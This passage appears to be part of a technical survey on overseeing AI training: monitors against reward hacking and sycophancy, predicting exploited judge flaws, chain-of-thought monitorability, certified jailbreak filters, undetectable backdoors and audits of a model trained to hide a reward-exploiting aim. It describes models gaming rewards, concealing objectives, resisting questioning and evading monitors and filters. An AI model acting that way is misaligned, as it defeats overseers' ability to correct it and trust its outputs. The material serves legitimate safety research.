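For the other two environments, Wong and colleagues combined a lower threshold with easier problems. They also discarded the answers that the probe flagged, and replaced the judge with a more capable one. The figures are changes in the rate of cheating, in percentage points, compared with no monitor:

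| Environment and monitor | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The probe worked even though it was a poor classifier, flagging 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of honest ones. Discarding half of the honest answers wastes data, but it doesn't penalize the policy for giving them.

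The probe largely failed on biographies. It caught 68% of the biographies with invented facts in test examples, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. A reference text supported 11% of the trained policy's claims, the same as with no monitor. With the improved judge, the figure rose from 23% before training to 32%. Discarding and easier prompts made the results slightly worse for this probe, so the recommendations don't always hold.

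The paper's performance measure for biographies adds up detail, correctness and quality. The unmonitored policy scored 1.46 on it, higher than the 1.25 with the improved judge. The judge's result counts as a success only if correctness deserves more weight than it has in this measure.

All these results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning. The researchers knew each loophole in advance, had labels for it, and used labelled examples from the environments to set several thresholds. A developer facing an unknown loophole would have no such labels. Larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways under the same pressure.

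### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Every judge has flaws, and a developer with limited time would like to fix the one the policy will find first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts this from how often the starting policy produces a certain kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepts such answers, both measured before training. Multiplying these two rates together and by the number of answers per training step gives the flaw's exposure, the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step at the start of training.

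Suppose each training step uses 256 answers. If the policy produces one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 6.1 accepted answers per step. If the policy produces another kind only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 0.7. The second flaw would look worse in a test of the judge alone, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner.

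Lyu and colleagues tested this with seven judges, 14 known kinds of worthless answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved mathematics problems. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. They then repeated four runs with one flaw blocked in each, and did six others with only two flaws planted in each. They recorded a prediction for each of these ten runs before training.

| Test | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone |
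|---|---|---|
| First flaw exploited, main runs | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| First flaw exploited, one flaw blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First flaw exploited, two flaws planted | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Telling exploited flaws from others (AUC) | 0.974 | 0.937 |

The AUC figures cover 24 of the main runs, and the gap between them is modest. Exposure is much more useful for deciding which of several serious flaws comes first. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379.

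The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives accepted answers advantages of roughly 1.9 and 0.7. An undeserved reward therefore moves the policy much further on a hard problem than on an easy one. This may also help explain why easier problems reduced cheating in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

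The method can rank only flaws that someone has already listed. On its own, the policy also produced the worthless answers in only 19 of about 175,000 samples, so the experimenters had to fine-tune it to produce them more often. Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In four of the six runs with two planted flaws, the policy first exploited the one it produced more often. In three of those four, the other flaw, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced it by step 300.

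### Keeping some signals out of the reward

Once a monitor's verdicts are part of the reward, the absence of flags is weaker evidence that the policy is not cheating. The policy may have stopped cheating, or the monitor may have stopped detecting it. Telling which has happened requires a check that was not used in training, like the gold evaluators used to assess reward models.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) says the strongest concern about training on a model's activations is that it could spoil interpretability tools as a test set. Researchers hope to use these tools to test models, for example to detect lies, and a test set is spoiled by training on it. A commenter on the post argues that a developer who trains only on a model's outputs can still inspect its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the developer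 trains on the chain of thought too, the activations are still left to inspect. After training on the activations as well, there may be nothing left to inspect.

OpenAI seems to follow this principle for the chain of thought. It disclosed that automated graders had read the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models, and it called this accidental, which implies that graders are not normally supposed to see it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence that the accident had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

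Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it readable. Drori and colleagues (2026), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that training on outputs alone can also obscure the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, however, reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scale does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But the news site TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

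The opposing argument is that a signal can't correct a model unless developers train on it. A probe may reveal that a policy agrees with patients only to please them, but the policy will keep doing so until its training changes. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. Some goals may be easier to specify from activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. He also doubts that developers have much ability to monitor models through activations that needs protecting yet, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

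Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further and proposes using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. Goodfire develops such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Another commenter on Nanda's post observes that a reward model with a linear head is already more or less a probe on the last layer, and that years of training on such scores don't seem to have ruined interpretability.

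Nanda worries more about retraining a probe every hundred steps than about leaving it fixed. After training against a fixed probe, developers can perhaps fit a new one to the finished policy, whereas repeated retraining may produce a policy on which no probe works. Wong and colleagues' measurements offer some support for the claim about fixed probes. Probes on distant layers, which were not used in the reward, gave much the same scores after training as before. Judges left out of the reward held up much less well, so a second judge of the same kind makes a poor held-out check.

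Developers can act on a held-out signal without adding it to the reward. They can stop a run, close the loophole and start again, or train several policies and keep the one that scores best on the check. This still puts optimization pressure on the signal, but far less than training on it does. Keeping the best of ten finished policies amounts to about 1.4 nats of selection by the best-of-$n$ formula. A single 400-step run in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, by comparison, exposes the monitor to 102,400 answers. Each further round of selection does make the check slightly less independent.

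## Testing, certifying and auditing a trained overseer

Suppose a health service wants to buy a classifier that flags answers that confirm a wrong diagnosis. The service can run the classifier on examples, ask for a mathematical guarantee, inspect how the classifier works internally, or ask for evidence of how the vendor trained it. To run examples, the service only needs to be able to submit text. To inspect the classifier, it usually needs the weights, and for evidence about training it also needs the vendor's data and records.

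### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ test cases, drawn independently from the kind of conversation it will see in use. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

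If the overseer makes no mistakes on 3,000 cases, the bound on its error rate is 0.1%. One mistake would raise the bound to about 0.16%. This kind of test works on any overseer, even one that outsiders can reach only through a vendor's interface, as long as somebody knows which verdicts are right.

The bound applies to an average case, but an attacker or a policy in training looks for exceptions. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one error in $m$ independent tries is $1-0.999^m$:

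| Tries | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If each error gives a bad answer the highest possible score, a reward model that made no mistakes in 3,000 tests could still pick a bad answer for 63% of prompts when it is used for best-of-$n$ selection among 1,000 candidates.

Keeping the chance of an error below 5% takes roughly 60 clean test cases for every try, or about six million for the 102,400 answers in one of Wong and colleagues' training runs. Even that is too few, because the calculation assumes that the tries are random draws from the test distribution, whereas policies and attackers learn from their earlier attempts.

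### Whether benchmarks predict results in training

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations that had not appeared in earlier tests. In most categories, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so random guessing gets 25%. One category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a good reward model's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers.

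They then checked whether the benchmark score predicts how well a reward model chooses answers. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The benchmark score correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87, but choosing among 16 answers is light optimisation, so the correlation may not hold when a model is optimised harder against the reward.

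The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning, where its scores could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A policy trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that did about as well as the DPO policy, provided the reward models matched the policy's base model and training prompts.

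Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly at training a policy because they started from a different model than the policy did. Reward models built on Llama's chat model, for example, often failed to improve a policy from the Tulu family, although both descend from the same Llama base. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

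The PPO results may also make the reward models look better than they are, because Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A reward model whose policy peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one whose policy reached the same peak and stayed there.

### Guaranteed detection of padded prompts

A guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has tried, so it needs an exact description of what the attacker can do. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider attackers who take a harmful prompt and add up to $d$ tokens. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works with any safety filter:

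1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete tokens in every way that could undo an addition of up to $d$ tokens, and run the filter on each shortened version.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any version.

One of the shortened versions must be the original harmful prompt. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check flags the padded prompt, whatever the attacker added. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts, which can be measured without running any attacks.

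Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, prompted to act as a classifier, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A small fine-tuned model, DistilBERT, caught all 120 harmful prompts in its test, although by the $3/n$ rule its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Without erase-and-check, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the counts are:

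| Where the attacker can add tokens | Calls for up to 3 tokens | Calls for up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | about $7\times10^{20}$ |

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the count grows in proportion to $d$ in the first row, to $nd$ in the second and to $n^d$ in the third. On one A100 GPU, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

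Each shortened version also adds another chance of a false alarm. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for inserted blocks of 10 to 30 tokens, DistilBERT wrongly flagged two of 120 safe prompts (1.7%). If that rate held in a deployment where one request in 100,000 is harmful, only about 1 in 1,670 flags would be correct.

The procedure suits small text classifiers. A judge that writes a thousand tokens before each verdict would be far too slow to check 1,811 versions, and a probe's host model would have to run again on most of them. But some probes and streaming classifiers have the guarantee against added endings without the procedure. In a model that processes text from left to right, later tokens can't change earlier activations, so if the verdict depends on the highest score so far, an added ending can't lower that score.

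Erase-and-check guarantees nothing against an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages.

### Guarantees against changed words

Later methods try to cover replaced words as well as added ones. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, criticise certificates based on deleting words as loose and expensive, and aim for tighter bounds against synonyms. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses random deletion. The system keeps $k$ of the prompt's $N$ meaningful tokens, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed $R$ tokens, the chance that a random selection contains none of them is

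$$\binom{N-R}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If the classifier sees random selections of 10 tokens from a 50-token prompt and an attacker changes 2 tokens, 64% of the selections contain neither change. The attacker can therefore affect at most 36% of them. If the classifier labelled more than about 86% of the selections from the original prompt "harmful", that verdict is certain to hold, because a majority will still have that label. With 4 changed tokens, the attacker can affect 60% of the selections and could overturn even a unanimous verdict. If each selection had 5 tokens instead of 10, a unanimous verdict would withstand up to 6 changes, but the classifier would have to recognise a harmful request from 5 tokens.

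Certificates can also rest on doubtful assumptions. The guarantee for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that randomly changes the prompt, assumes that altering a set number of characters always breaks the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probability that the attack breaks, which makes the guarantee probabilistic too.

### Verifying a classifier's last layer

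Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. Ideally it would cover the whole classifier, but existing methods don't scale to large language models, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "all harmful prompts". *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) therefore verifies only the final layer. The researchers record the last hidden representation of many known harmful prompts, draw a box around these points, and check whether the classifier would flag every point in the box.

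The answer takes one line of arithmetic, because the final layer is a weighted sum. If the $i$-th number in the representation ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ inside the box and has weight $w_i$, the lowest score is

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b.$$

Suppose two numbers have weights 2 and −1, $b$ is zero, and the harmful prompts range from 1 to 3 on the first number and from 0 to 4 on the second. The lowest score is $2-4=-2$, which gives a probability of 12%. With a threshold of 50%, verification fails, even if no real prompt has 1 as its first number and 4 as its second.

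Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and used 10,000 toxic examples to draw the boxes. None of the classifiers passed. Some of the toxic examples themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so empty corners weren't the only cause. A box that contains a misclassified example has to fail, so running the classifiers on all 10,000 examples would have revealed the same problem.

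The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts in its ordinary test. By the $3/n$ rule, it could still miss 3% of such prompts.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful representations and calculated what share of each distribution lay above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold, BERT reached 100%, but it also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts. These percentages are reliable only if the distributions fit the representations well.

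The box calculation would work for any overseer that ends in a weighted sum, which includes probes and scalar reward models but not judges that generate text. It can't show what representation a new text will have, since that depends on the rest of the network.

For some policies, a perfect guard is impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on texts containing a certain phrase, but not for a ban on programs that would ever delete a file if run. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can still stop the deletion. The theorem gives no minimum for the average error rate, so it doesn't show that guards work badly in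 practice.

### Two classifiers with the same verdicts

Suppose that in every conversation the health service has saved, the answers that confirm a wrong diagnosis also sound confident. One classifier might learn to compare the diagnosis with the symptoms, and another to detect a confident tone. Both would label every saved conversation the same way, so every test on that data would give them the same result. Their labels would differ on answer C, which confirms the wrong diagnosis but adds a disclaimer.

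If the health service can find conversations on which the classifiers disagree, a physician can label them and the service can test which classifier is right. The harder case is when nobody has such conversations or nobody can label them reliably. An auditor then has to compare how the classifiers reach their verdicts, for example with the sparse autoencoder features described earlier for reward models. If switching off a "confident tone" feature changes one classifier's verdicts, that classifier relies on tone.

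This works when the unwanted cue is easy to recognise. But suppose one classifier detects wrong diagnoses and the other detects diagnoses that most physicians would call wrong. Their features could respond to the same passages. Since people name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, they would probably give both features the same name.

Rules and rubrics avoid part of the problem, because people can tell two different rules apart by reading them. But the model that applies a rubric can still rely on cues that the rubric doesn't mention.

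### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest vendor could plant a hidden difference on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a vendor can deliver a classifier that looks normal but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can change an input slightly and get whatever verdict they want. Goldwasser and colleagues have separate results for auditors who can only submit inputs and auditors who can read the weights:

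| | Auditor submits inputs | Auditor reads the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers covered | Any | Two kinds of small network built on random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called planted clique, are hard |
| What the vendor alters | The finished classifier | Only the random numbers used in training |

Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, an auditor without the key can't find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the clean one, and running a billion tests instead of a hundred wouldn't help. In the right-hand column, the vendor can use exactly the data and training procedure that the client specified, and an efficient way to detect the backdoor would still solve a problem that cryptographers believe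 to be hard.

The theorems show what a dishonest trainer could do, but they give no reason to think that honest training produces backdoors. The networks in the right-hand column have a single hidden layer of random features, and training adjusts only the output weights. Developers train language models by gradient descent on all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights would survive such training. The other construction works for any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads the weights.

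Retraining the classifier a little may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends backdoors that are undetectable even with visible weights to a broader class of networks and to language models. It assumes that training ends with obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that honest vendors would have to obfuscate their models too. This limits how far the 2024 result applies to ordinary models. The 2026 paper claims a stronger kind of backdoor, which no algorithm can detect from the classifier, however much computing power the algorithm has.

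A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a classifier's verdicts over noisy copies of an input makes small changes to the input ineffective, provided the buyer knows roughly how large the changes can be. Erase-and-check offers similar protection for text. Its guarantee holds however the filter was trained, so it covers a backdoored filter if the trigger adds at most $d$ tokens and the filter catches the prompt without them. A vendor who knows about either defence can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

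### Checking how the vendor trained the overseer

A buyer could ask for proof of how the vendor trained the classifier, instead of searching the finished classifier for a backdoor. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure that can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

The simplest way to verify how a model was trained is to repeat the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the record this requires, called a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings (including the random seed), and snapshots of the weights saved along the way. Training is nearly deterministic once the data and settings are fixed, so a verifier who repeats it should end up with almost the same weights. But a full repeat takes as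 much computation as the original run, and developers may refuse to hand over their data.

With the snapshots, a verifier can repeat a few short stretches of training instead of the whole run. This would catch large-scale fraud but could easily miss small-scale fraud. In *SAFER*, about 500 corrupted comparisons were enough to make a reward model clearly worse on safety. If a vendor put all 500 into one of 200 stretches and lied about that stretch, a verifier who repeated ten stretches at random would have a 5% chance of finding it.

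Choi and colleagues check training data using the fact that models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen. A snapshot of the model taken during training can therefore show whether the vendor used a given example. In their experiments, their methods caught every attack known from earlier work on proving how a model was trained, though new attacks could still succeed.

They also describe a way for the developer to commit to a random seed in advance. This matters because a developer can plant the backdoors that survive inspection of the weights by tampering only with the random numbers. The developer could still commit to a malicious seed, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, or that several servers generate it together.

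How practical it is to repeat an overseer's training depends on the overseer. OpenAI's rule-based rewards have so few fitted weights that anyone with the data could refit them on a laptop. An auditor with access to the host model could retrain a probe from scratch. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours to train. Reinforcement learning also trains a judge on text it generates itself, so an exact repeat would have to reproduce every randomly sampled token.

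Most overseers also start from an existing language model. The vendor may be able to prove how it fine-tuned that model but know little about how it was trained before that.

Even a complete proof would show only that the vendor used the labels it advertised. If the contractors who supplied those labels preferred confident doctors, an honestly trained reward model would score them higher too.

### A blind audit with and without the training data

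It is hard to tell how much access to weights and data helps an auditor, because nobody knows what there is to find in an ordinary model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) addressed this by training a model to have a known flaw. The researchers invented 52 reward-model errors, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They used synthetic documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

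The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 habits. Further training taught it to conceal that aim.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data.

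The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fastest team took 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a sparse autoencoder, which requires the model's activations, to look for features active on text about AI systems with worrying behaviour, and these features led it to that data. An ordinary search of the training data for the same phrase worked just as well.

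Access to the activations helped more when the auditor started from a symptom. For example, while the model was writing a suspicious omelette recipe with chocolate in it, features related to reward-model errors were active, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. Searching the data for the recipe would only bring up more recipes.

The comparison is weak evidence because it included only four teams. If exactly one team had been certain to fail for unrelated reasons, there would have been a 25% chance that it was the team without the data. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance.

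Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to resist questioning, methods that used only its outputs revealed its aim in close to 0% of attempts. Two of these methods had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model. They found a feature inside the Llama model that was active when the model exploited many different errors, but the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. They did not ask any auditors to investigate the model, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't already know its aim would have recognised what the feature meant.

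Both models were trained on documents that listed the errors, so an auditor with the data could read the list. An ordinary reward model's training data contains no such list. An auditor investigating a preference for confident doctors would find thousands of comparisons, most of them reasonable individually, and would have to think of counting how often the more confident answer won.
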